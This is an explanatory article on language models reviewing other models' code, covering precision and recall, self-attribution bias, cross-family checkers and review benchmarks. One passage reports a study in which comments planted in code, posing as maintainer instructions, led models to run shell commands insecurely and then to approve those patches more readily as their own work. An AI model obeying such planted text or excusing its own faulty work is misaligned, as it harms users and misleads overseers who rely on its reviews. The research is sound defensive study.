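# Using one language model to check code written by another, and the role of reference models

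## What it means to have one model check another's code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. For decades, programmers did this for one another. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code on request, now both write and review changes. A writer model makes a change, and a checker model, which is either a different model or the same model started afresh, looks for errors in it. The checker may read the code, run it, or do both.

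Software that comments on code is older than language models. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces it from pattern matching and rule-based checkers, through classifiers that predicted whether a reviewer would comment on a change, to CodeReviewer, a model trained on a large collection of changes and their review comments. CodeAgent came later and uses several models with separate roles to review a change together. The early tools each did one narrow job, while a checker model today is given the whole change and asked whether anything is wrong with it.

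### One change, from diff to merge

Programmers keep a program's files in a repository, a store that records every version. A proposed change comes in a pull request, a request for the repository's owners to accept the change. The pull request consists mainly of the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. Once somebody accepts the request, the change merges into the shared code.

GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, describes a small fault that its checker model caught in code for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The code asked a search engine to sort results by four categories. A loop should have added the categories to the query one after another. Instead it stored each of them under the same label, so that each wiped out the one before. Reduced to its essentials, and with invented names, the diff would look like this:

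```
+ query = {}
+ for category in ["author", "subject", "language", "year"]:
+     query["facet"] = category
```

When the loop ends, the query holds only "year", so three of the four categories are missing from every search. The program raises no error, and the code looks tidy enough that someone skimming it could easily approve it.

The diff then goes to the checker, and products differ in how they check it. In the one that Anthropic's *Code Review* documents, several agents (models that can take steps on their own, such as opening files) search the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each for a different class of fault. A further step tests each suspected fault against the code's actual behaviour and discards those that fail the test. For each remaining fault, the author receives a severity, a file and line number, and a one-sentence description. For the loop, the entry might read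 "Important, line 3, each pass overwrites the previous category, so the query carries only the last one."

Anthropic's product reports problems but neither approves nor blocks a pull request. The author can fix the line and resubmit, or merge anyway if they think the report is mistaken. A team can also set a rule that blocks merging while an "Important" finding remains. GitHub's checker often runs earlier, before a pull request exists. The model that wrote the code receives the criticism, revises its code and shows the user what it changed and why.

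### Reading, running and proving

Reading means working out from the text what the code would do. A checker that reads the loop can notice that the label never changes. Reading can find any kind of fault, including one nobody thought to test for, but it guarantees nothing because the checker may misunderstand the code.

Running means executing the code on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the correct output. Here, a test that checks only whether the search finishes without an error will pass despite the fault, but a test that counts the categories in the query will fail because it finds one where there should be four. That result is reliable for the inputs tested but doesn't show how the code behaves on others. It also depends on someone knowing that the count should be four. Testers call a source of the correct output for a given input a test oracle. It can be a written requirement,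 an older program or a person's judgement. For much software, no oracle is easy to obtain.

A proof covers every input at once. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. A person or a model then constructs a mathematical argument that the code always does it, and a separate program verifies the argument step by step. For the loop, the specification might be that every category in the list appears in the finished query. No proof of this can exist, because it is false for any list with two different categories. But if the specification is only that the finished query contains some category from the list, the faulty loop can be proved to meet it for every non-empty list. A proof therefore doesn't show that the specification itself is right.

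A checker can combine methods. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker from OpenAI that reads the diff, searches the rest of the repository and runs code.

### Found, missed and falsely reported

Suppose a checker examines ten changes, four of which contain a defect, and reports a defect in five.

| | The change has a defect | The change has no defect |
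|---|---|---|
| **Checker reports a defect** | 3 (found) | 2 (false alarms) |
| **Checker reports nothing** | 1 (missed) | 4 (rightly passed) |

Recall is the share of real defects that the checker reports, here three out of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of the checker's reports that are real defects, here three out of five, or 60%. A false alarm is a report of a defect that is not there.

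Real counts are more complicated because one change can contain many defects. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports an average of 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines. A checker may also flag a faulty change for the wrong reason, which is both a miss and a false alarm.

It is easy to raise either figure by letting the other fall. A checker that flags all ten changes has a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. If it flags only the change it rates most likely to be faulty, and that change is faulty, its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. Precision also depends on how common defects are. If the same checker reviews 100 changes, of which only four are faulty, and still catches three of the defects and flags a third of the sound changes, it makes three true reports and 32 false ones. Its precision is then under 9%, although the checker is no worse than before.

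Trębacz and colleagues chose to give up some recall for precision, on the grounds that people stop using a noisy reviewer. They want findings that maximise this quantity:

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here *p* is the probability that the report is true, *S* is the loss that a true report prevents, *V* is the effort of having a person look into the report, and *F* is the further harm a false alarm does. In an invented example, catching a defect saves 60 minutes, looking into a report takes 10, and a false alarm does a further 20 minutes' worth of harm. At a precision of 60%, the average report saves the team 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. At 9%, it loses them about 23 minutes.

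The bottom row of the table is much harder to fill in than the top one, because users can see and judge every report, but nobody sees a missed defect until it causes trouble. Anthropic states that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its checker's findings as incorrect. That figure is evidence about precision, though it overstates precision if engineers ignore some bad findings instead of marking them, and it doesn't measure recall. Counting the missed defects requires another way to find out where the code is wrong, usually with the help of some kind of reference.

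### What "reference" can mean

A reference implementation is a trusted program whose outputs are treated as correct. Hardware engineers call it a golden model or a reference model, though it need not involve a language model. An engineer runs it and the new code on the same inputs and investigates every difference. An older version of Open Library's search that still sent all four categories could serve as one.

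A reference solution is the answer stored with a task in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. When the tasks come from real repositories, the reference solution is often the fix that the project's developers made. It shows that the task can be solved, but code that looks nothing like it may also be correct.

A reference model, for the purpose of judging a checker, is another language model of known performance whose verdicts or scores serve as a comparison. For example, GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as its checker, against the score of Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. Such a comparison can rank one system above or below another, but it can't establish that any particular verdict is correct, because the reference model makes mistakes too. In reinforcement learning, the term instead means a frozen copy that keeps a model in training from drifting too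 far.

### Why review has become the bottleneck

At some companies, models now write most of the code. Claude writes 90% of the code at Anthropic, the company that develops it, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share above 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic and Google, the two companies with prominent figures for AI-written code, both sell the models in question. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval. According to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026), by October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the percentage no longer worth tracking. Nobody has a comparable measurement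 for the whole industry. The closest figure EconoTimes cites is for a much looser category. In a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-analysis tools, respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. People do not read any faster than they did in May. At ten minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours of reading a day, the full working time of more than 600 people.

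Less extreme workplaces are under pressure too. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*, summarises a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The figures call for some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain from the findings. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Asked how well they follow such code, 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

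The public record shows far less of this than the LeadDev survey would suggest. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents on GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. Only 8.8% of them had received a review from an identifiable AI product, and 1.6% from a product other than the one that wrote the code. LeadDev asked about the habits of organisations, while Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted individual changes in public repositories, where a check run on a programmer's own machine leaves no review. They treat their counts as lower bounds. The number of pull requests with an AI review rose from 97 in the first quarter of 2025 (the sum of their two groups) to more than 80,000 in the third.

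### Two claims behind the method

Giving the reading to another model rests on a hope with two parts, and the evidence for each needs separate testing.

One argument for having one model check another's code is that finding a fault is easier than avoiding one. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, whereas refuting a proposed change usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and checks. In their trial, a reviewer with a small fraction of the writer's computing power still caught a large share of the serious defects in the test set. But the set contained only defects that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so the trial could not measure how many defects had gone unnoticed. The argument also has a gap, because a single bad input is enough to refute a change, but clearing it requires ruling out every fault. Users are tempted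 to assume that a report with no findings has done this.

The other claim is that a second model makes different errors from the first. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing, because its training is the same. Its product therefore pairs models from different developers. A GPT model checks Claude's work, and since May 2026 a Claude model has checked GPT's (GitHub, 2026). OpenAI instead uses the same underlying model as writer and reviewer, with different tasks, so its approach relies almost entirely on the first claim.

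An example shows how much the second claim matters. Suppose the writer leaves a defect in 10 of every 100 changes, and the checker has shown a recall of 80% on defects in general. The checker will miss about two of the ten faulty changes if the writer's defects are no harder for it to catch than others, but all ten if they are exactly the kind it overlooks. The relevant figure is therefore the checker's recall on the writer's own mistakes, which a test on other people's bugs may not measure.

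## Choosing the checker: the same model, a fresh session or a different model

A team that has a model check its code must decide how much the checker should have in common with the writer model. The closest option is to ask the writer model, in the same conversation, whether its code is right. The second is to start a fresh session, where the checker can be the same model but sees only the code and not the exchange that produced it. The third is to use a sibling model from the same family, meaning that the same developer made both models and they share an architecture or a training lineage, as Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet do. The last is to use a model from a different family, such as a GPT model to check Claude's work.

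*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review system at GA technologies that starts each reviewing agent without the conversation history of the agent that launches it. The UT Austin lecture slides *Models should verify each other* recommend also switching to a different model, in a fresh session that can read the code but not edit it. On public GitHub, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 208,145 AI-written pull requests with a review from the product that wrote them and 45,269 with a review from another product. Of the reviewed pull requests written by GitHub's Copilot, 95.7% had a review from Copilot, while other products reviewed nearly all of those written by Claude Code and Cursor. These counts don't show how often a model reviews code from its own model family, because one product can run models from several developers.

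### What distance can change

A defect ships when the writer makes it and the checker misses it:

$$P(\text{defect ships}) = P(\text{writer errs}) \times P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{writer errs})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". For simplicity, the formula allows at most one defect per change and assumes that someone fixes whatever the checker finds. It holds however closely the two models are related. Choosing a different checker can change only the second factor, which is the checker's miss rate on this writer's defects.

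Suppose one model introduces a defect in 10% of its changes and the model checking them misses 30% of those defects. Then 3% of changes ship with a defect. Now suppose half of the defects come from one misconception that both models share, such as that a library function returns times in UTC when it returns local time. The checker misses all of those defects and 30% of the rest, so 6.5% of changes ship with a defect. A stronger checker that shares the misconception but misses only 10% of the other defects lowers the figure to 5.5%. A checker without the misconception lowers it to 3%, even if it is otherwise no stronger than the original. But if a checker without the misconception misses 70% of all defects, 7% of changes ship with one, and the team would do better to keep the original.

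Distance and ability both affect the second factor, and they can affect it in opposite directions. Their effects are hard to separate in experiments because replacing one model with another usually changes both.

### Leaving the conversation

Moving the check to a fresh session keeps the same model and removes only the conversation in which it wrote the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this change on ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked each model to rate pieces of work, including code, and varied where the work appeared in the conversation. In one version, the model wrote a patch and rated it in the same reply. In another, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, a user's message presented the patch at the start of a new conversation. For ratings of correctness, the patches were attempts at problems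 from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests that decide whether an attempt works.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests above a randomly chosen one that fails, with a tie counting as half. A checker that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates passing patches above failing ones scores 1.

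In a new conversation the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Given one working and one failing patch, the checker rated the failing one higher in about one pair in a hundred in the new conversation, and in eight to eleven in the other arrangements. This was mostly because the ratings of failing patches rose, while those of working patches changed less. A team that accepts every patch above a fixed rating would therefore let more bad ones through. The article's text attributes these scores to Claude Sonnet 4, but the chart's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code, so they are best read as an example from one model, not an average over ten.

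Khullar and colleagues also ran a security test. They planted comments in the code that looked like instructions from its maintainers to do something unsafe, such as running shell commands in an insecure way. They kept the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

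This bias appeared when the patch sat in the conversation as the model's own output, and it was strongest when the model really had produced it. Telling the model that it wrote the patch did not have the same effect. In a new conversation, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the researchers labelled the patch as the model's own, labelled it as another model's or left it unlabelled. Letting the model reason for longer did not consistently help. Copying the patch into a new conversation avoids the problem, even if the model is told who wrote it.

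This bias is easy to overlook in testing. When the checker rated another model's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the patches were presented as the checker's own earlier turn. A team that tests self-checking on existing patches written by others will therefore measure 0.99, but get closer to 0.9 in use.

The same model judged its own patches almost perfectly in a new conversation, scoring 0.99. This suggests that the original conversation caused the trouble in this test, not an inability to recognize its own mistakes left by training. The result may not hold for harder reviews, because the exchanges were short and the researchers had picked issues that a weaker model failed to solve. The score also leaves almost no room for improvement, so the test can't show whether a different model would have done better.

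### Preference for one's own output

A fresh session removes the conversation but doesn't change the checker's training, so the checker may show self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output over someone else's when choosing between the two. Khullar and colleagues measured a different bias, in which the same work gets a different rating depending on where it appears.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answer when that answer really is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) notes that earlier studies had found the tendency to be more pronounced in larger and more capable models, as one would expect if some of it were justified. According to Khullar and colleagues' summary of the paper, on tasks with checkable answers the tendency does harm mainly where the model is wrong. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable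 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work, which quality can't explain.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write texts from instructions and used a program to confirm that a draft broke them. The models then had to accept or reject a correction that the program had verified. They showed no detectable tendency to hold on to their own drafts. The study used texts, not code, but the situation resembles a writer model receiving a sound review comment.

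The best choice of checker depends largely on the checker's task. Self-preference matters most when a model picks the best of several candidate patches and one of them is its own. In ordinary review there is only one diff, so the checker has no alternatives to compare it with. The greater risk there is that the checker repeats the mistaken assumption behind the defect, which can happen even if it doesn't favour its own code.

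### How much a different family adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of writer-checker pairs, with 37 openly available models. Each model solved problems and judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The nine benchmarks cover mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge, but not coding, so the results apply to code only by analogy.

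To compare pairs, the researchers defined "verifier gain". Suppose a writer keeps producing solutions until the checker accepts one. After enough attempts, the chance that the accepted solution is correct approaches the share of correct solutions among all those the checker would accept. Verifier gain is the improvement over the writer working alone:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a$$

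Here *a* is the writer's accuracy, *t* is the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Lu and colleagues call the fraction the checker's precision, meaning the precision of its approvals, though in code review the term usually refers to the precision of defect reports. The quantity *f* is the second factor of the shipping formula, the chance that the checker misses an error the writer made.

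If a writer is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 50% of its wrong ones, the checker will accept 54 correct and 20 wrong solutions out of every 100. Its approvals are right 73% of the time, a gain of 13 points over the writer's 60%. If it accepted only 20% of the wrong solutions, its approvals would be right 87% of the time, a gain of 27 points. A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, because a checker that approves everything has a gain of zero but would still be 95% accurate if the writer were right 95% of the time.

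Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking siblings' solutions, and most from checking those of other families. The differences were larger for models that were better at solving problems, which accepted more wrong solutions from themselves or a sibling and slightly fewer from another family. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the texts into lists of numbers and comparing those. Checkers accepted wrong solutions more often when the two models' solutions were more similar. This also held among pairs from different families, so it supports the idea of shared blind spots more directly than the comparison of families does.

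Part of the reason self-checking adds little is less worrying. Newer models trained to reason at length often check their work as they go. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model has already checked its work once, fewer errors remain for it to find on a second check.

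Some of the study's "cross-family" pairs also share much of their ancestry, because its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. If shared ancestry weakens a check, a checker from a different family may help more than the study found.

Whether these findings apply to code depends partly on the defect. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles, where a checker can confirm an answer by working through it, than for factual questions, where confirming an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Code review involves both kinds of checking. A checker can find a loop that overwrites its own results by tracing the loop, but it has to know a library to notice a wrong assumption about it.

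### One outsider or two of the same

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this choice on software material. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted defects, so that the experimenter knew what there was to find. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed the work. Between them, they covered ten arrangements of 90 sessions each.

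The table gives average scores for the arrangements where the review prompt contained only the work, not the original request. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only if both are high.

| Checker of Claude's work | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation, asked to look again | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
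| Claude, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

Of all the arrangements, only asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. The fresh session beat a single review in the same conversation by only 1.5 points of F1, which could easily be chance. Khullar and colleagues found a large effect, but they asked for a rating, while Song asked for a list of faults. A model may have less opportunity to be lenient when the task is to find something wrong, though neither study tested that explanation. Since a fresh session takes little effort, a team can reasonably use one before the question is settled.

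Two reviews found more defects when they came from different models. In the first run, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 defects and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 defects, fewer than they would have if their successes had been independent. GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 150 (43%). At that rate it would have found about 24 of Claude's 56, and the pair would have found 56 + 64 − 24 = 96. Instead, it found 35 of the 56 defects Claude found (63%) but only 29 of the 94 Claude missed (31%). Anyone who adds a second checker to catch what the first one missed should expect recall of around 31% on those defects.

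Some of this overlap would occur between any two checkers, because some defects are easier to find than others. Programs written by separate teams also tend to fail on the same inputs, and unrelated language models often give the same wrong answers in tests. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third checker raised the total share of defects found only from 56.7% to 58.0%, the equivalent of two more defects.

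It is less clear that GPT-5.4 helped because it was a different model. On its own, it found as many defects as two sessions of Claude together, so it may simply have been the better reviewer on this material. If so, two reviews by GPT-5.4 should find about as many defects as one review by each model. Song compared these pairings on the 29 pieces of work for which every session had succeeded. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 defects, and the mixed pair found 82. The gain of 4.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the true effect could be zero.

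The outside models did better on the tutorials, but Claude in a fresh session led on the ten code modules. Its F1 there was 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. Claude's lead came from precision. GPT-5.4 with the request had slightly higher recall on code, 40.0% to 36.7%, but only 35.6% of its reports matched a planted defect, compared with 46.9% of Claude's. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code understands its patterns better. Unfamiliarity seems to have caused some of the outside models' false alarms. Of their 1,995 false alarms on all the material, 136 claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the checker was unfamiliar with it.

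Withholding the original request had mixed effects. Song hypothesised that a checker that sees only the work would judge it more independently, because it has to assess the work on its merits instead of ticking off requirements. Overall F1 rose from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but stayed at about 32% for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and most of the gain for Flash disappears if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. GPT-5.4's score on code fell from 37.2% to 29.8%, which is a reason not to withhold requirements from a strong checker by default.

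The experiment has several weaknesses. It has only one author. A program matched the reports to the planted defects, and it could credit a report that named the right line but described the defect wrongly. It also counted a report of a real defect that had not been planted as a false alarm. All the material was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the keyword matching may have undercounted Claude's finds. The records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions that nobody can check against the model's raw output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was doubtful. Results also varied widely, with the three fresh-session runs finding 56, 37 and 29 defects using the same model on the same task. Mixed pairs from other combinations of runs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the defects, while pairs of Claude sessions found between 30.0% and 42.7%.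 The advantage of mixing therefore doesn't depend on one unusually good run, but its size is uncertain.

A deeper limitation is that Claude inserted the defects on instruction, rather than making them unknowingly because of a misconception. The experiment therefore measures recall on a general assortment of defects, while the shipping formula requires recall on the writer's own errors. Planted defects will tend to hide shared misconceptions, which may be the main danger of using the same model. Song also looked for the effect in an older collection of errors that models had made without being told to. A mixed pair found about as many of these as two reviews by the same model, with a difference of 0.5 points and a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. But those reviews gave only a yes or no on each answer, and the models dated from early 2024.

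### When the outsider is weaker

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on code in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They gave 116 competitive programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each model review its own drafts and the other's, so any errors in the drafts were ones the models had made themselves. The reviewer was given the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return either the draft unchanged or a new version. Hidden tests determined whether a program was correct.

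Claude was the stronger writer, with 106 correct drafts to GPT-5.5's 83. Separating the wrong drafts from the right ones shows what each reviewer did with them:

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 (89.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 (91.4%) |
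| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 (82.8%) |

On Claude's drafts, GPT-5.5, the weaker model, repaired exactly as many errors as Claude did. Using a different model as the checker brought no measurable benefit, though with only ten wrong drafts a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The loss came entirely from drafts that had been correct. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method of finding medians with one that failed the tests.

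The shipping formula leaves this out, because it assumes that a checker can only help. If the checker's changes go straight into the code, a second term is necessary:

$$P(\text{wrong at the end}) = e\,m + (1-e)\,b$$

In this version, *e* is the chance that the draft is wrong, *m* the chance that the checker fails to repair a wrong draft, and *b* the chance that it breaks a correct one. A different model is a worse checker than the same model in a fresh session when the additional correct drafts it breaks outnumber the additional wrong drafts it repairs. The better the writer, the harder it is for a different model to be the better checker. Claude had more than ten correct drafts for every wrong one, so a rise of one percentage point in *b* cancels a drop of more than ten points in *m*. GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's correct drafts, while Claude broke 3%. Even if GPT-5.5 had repaired all ten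 wrong drafts, the result would have been 103 correct programs, fewer than Claude produced without review.

The study's design probably exaggerates the harm, because a reviewer that must return a program has more opportunity to make unnecessary changes than one that can only comment. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to intervene. In the UT Austin slides, only the writer edits the code, which avoids the problem. The writer must answer every finding but can reject it with evidence, so a false alarm takes time to answer but does further damage only if the writer accepts it. The study also covers just one pair of models on small, self-contained problems. One of the "repairs" only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the code.

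The effect of using a different model as the checker should be easier to see when the two models are about equally able. In an August 2026 blog post, clementzach compared two inexpensive models at similar prices, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on about 400 simple Python problems. The odds of catching a bug were about a third lower when the checker was the model that had written the code. In the post's statistical model, recall was roughly 30–35% for a different checker and 23–26% for the same one. The post also reports an overall recall of 12.1%, which doesn't fit those figures, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than the recall levels. Reviews seldom turned a failing program into a working one, so there was no detectable difference in the share of programs still wrong at the end.

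A model's size and price are poor guides to how well it checks code. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) compared five models as reviewers on 150 code samples. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an F1 of 0.365 versus 0.343, at less than a third of the cost. They did not test how well Haiku checks code written by Sonnet, and there is little evidence on how well models check code from others in the same family. The small gains within families that Lu and colleagues found on other tasks suggest treating a checker from the same family more like the same model than like one from a different family.

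When the writer is a strong model, a fresh session of the same model is a safer checker than a clearly weaker model from another family, at least if the checker can change the code. A model of similar ability from another family is worth adding, ideally as a second reviewer alongside the fresh session. If the other model is much stronger than the writer, it may be better to let it write the code. Claude alone solved 91.4% of Xiang and colleagues' problems at 23 cents each, while having GPT-5.5 write and Claude review solved 89.7% at 44 cents each.

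## What to show the checker and what to ask of it

A checker can reach different verdicts on the same change depending on what its prompt contains and how the request is worded. The simplest prompt contains the diff and a question. A team can also let the checker open any file in the repository, run the program, and read the requirements or the writer model's working notes. Each addition makes the review slower and more expensive, and some can make it less reliable.

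### Opening the repository

A diff leaves out most of what a change depends on. Suppose a function used to return an empty list when it found nothing, and the change makes it return no value. Code in another file still loops over the result and will now crash, but the diff doesn't show that code. A checker given only the diff may miss the bug or guess at it, and some of those guesses will be false alarms. If it can also open the other file, it can check whether the code there handles the missing value.

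Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as a code reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects and had people judge its comments. With only the diff, the model made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also search the repository and run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained specifically for reviewing, made even fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

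*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that extra context made reviews worse. The benchmark contains 350 pull requests and the comments human reviewers made on them, and Kumar scored eight models on 100 of these. Each model reviewed each pull request in three versions. The leanest contained the diff and a short summary of the change. The next added code from the changed files, and the fullest also added an outline of the tests. Every model did best with the leanest version. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.190 to 0.135 and then to 0.122 as context was added. Two Mistral models recovered slightly at the last step but stayed well below their starting scores. Even with the leanest version, no model found more than about 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised.

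Adding nearby unchanged code to the prompt lowered scores most on the pull requests where it should have helped most, those whose issues can't be understood without it. Sonnet's score on these fell from 0.22 to 0.10, but it barely changed on pull requests whose issues were visible in the diff itself. Kumar concludes that models lose track of the changed lines when other code surrounds them.

There are other possible explanations. OpenAI's reviewer chose which files to open, so it could follow up a particular suspicion. Kumar's models could not open or run anything and relied on excerpts that a program had picked in advance. Those excerpts may also have left less room for the diff. The second version added file content with a planned size of 400 to 800 tokens (words or parts of words), but the whole prompt grew by only about 200 tokens, to 2,200. Unless the excerpts were much shorter than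 planned, something else in the prompt must have shrunk, and the diff was the largest part. Space was already tight, since the median pull request in the benchmark changed six files and the prompt had room for the diffs of at most four.

The two tests also score comments differently. In OpenAI's test, people judged whether each comment was right and whether it mattered. In SWE-PRBench, a language-model judge decides whether the checker's comments match those of the human reviewers. A correct finding that no human reviewer made doesn't raise recall, and too many such findings lower the score. Extra context could therefore help a model find real faults and still lower its score. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reduces this problem by also collecting bugs that developers noticed only after a change had merged. The models differed too, as OpenAI was testing GPT-5 and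 Kumar's eight include older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating these explanations. It tested five models on the same 200 pull requests in several setups, including without extra context, with three pasted excerpts of similar code, and as agents in Claude Code, a coding tool that lets a model explore the repository. Experienced engineers checked the 1,505 entries in its list of known issues. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

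| Model | Diff, title and description | With pasted excerpts | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.9%, 8.7% | 42.9%, 8.0% | 10.1%, 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5%, 5.6% | 36.4%, 5.1% | 4.8%, 11.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6%, 11.3% | 27.0%, 11.0% | 4.7%, 11.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1%, 7.0% | 47.2%, 6.7% | 3.0%, 9.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27.4%, 9.4% | 24.3%, 10.2% | 4.4%, 15.3% |

The pasted excerpts made little difference, which suggests that Kumar's large losses came from something more specific than extra code. Working as an agent raised every model's precision, though only slightly for GLM-4.7, and cut every model's recall by at least three-quarters. This agrees with OpenAI's result on false alarms but not on recall. The agents also commented far less (Claude made about 0.09 comments per patch, compared with 1.72 without extra context), so the figures reflect both the benefit of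 opening files and a much stricter threshold for commenting.

Much of what a reviewer needs may be in the diff. The engineers judged that 754 of the 1,505 issues required only the diff. Without extra context, GPT-5.2 found 51% of those and 43% of the issues they thought required knowledge of other files or the pull request's description.

The design of the tools matters too. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes a reviewer from Alibaba that replaces the general command line with a few tools for reading and searching files, each of which returns a limited amount of text. One agent reviews each changed file. A separate step then compares each comment with the diff and deletes any that the diff contradicts. This step never receives the reviewing agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system reached an F1 of 25.1%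 on AACR-Bench, against 11.6% for the same model in Claude Code. Across the models tested, it used between a fifteenth and a fifth as many tokens as Claude Code. The comparison may favor the system, because some of its developers also built AACR-Bench, and an internal review system supplied some of the benchmark's known issues.

The evidence favours letting the checker fetch what it needs over pasting in code that might be relevant. The most likely benefit is fewer false alarms. Recall may also rise, but that seems to depend on the model's training and on how readily it comments.

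### The requirements and the writer's notes

A checker can spot some faults, such as a loop that never ends, without knowing what the code is for. Whether a function that rounds prices down is correct, however, depends on the requirements. Song's test of withholding the original request had mixed results, but the defects planted for the test did not have to violate that request.

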